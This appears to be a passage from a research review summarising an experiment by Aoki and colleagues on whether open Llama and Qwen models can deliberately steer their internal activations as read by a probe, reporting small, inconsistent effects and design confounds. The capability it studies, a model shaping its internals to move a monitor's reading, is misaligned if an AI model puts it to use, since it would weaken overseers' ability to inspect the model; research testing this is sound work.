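Aoki and colleagues tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Of 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and measure, 45 differed significantly in the direction expected under control. All the effects were small (standardised sizes below 0.5) and inconsistent across models and datasets. In the middle layer on the sentiment task, the probe's reading rose over the turns in every condition, even when the scores were random. Someone who compared the last turn with the first would have mistaken this drift for control.

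The design does not hold everything else constant. The models repeated the sentence correctly 93.7% of the time on average, so their outputs were not always the same. They had also read different scores in different conditions, which could affect their activations without any deliberate control. Even if the effect were larger, showing deliberate control would require a comparison with runs in which the models saw the same scores but were not instructed to maximise them.
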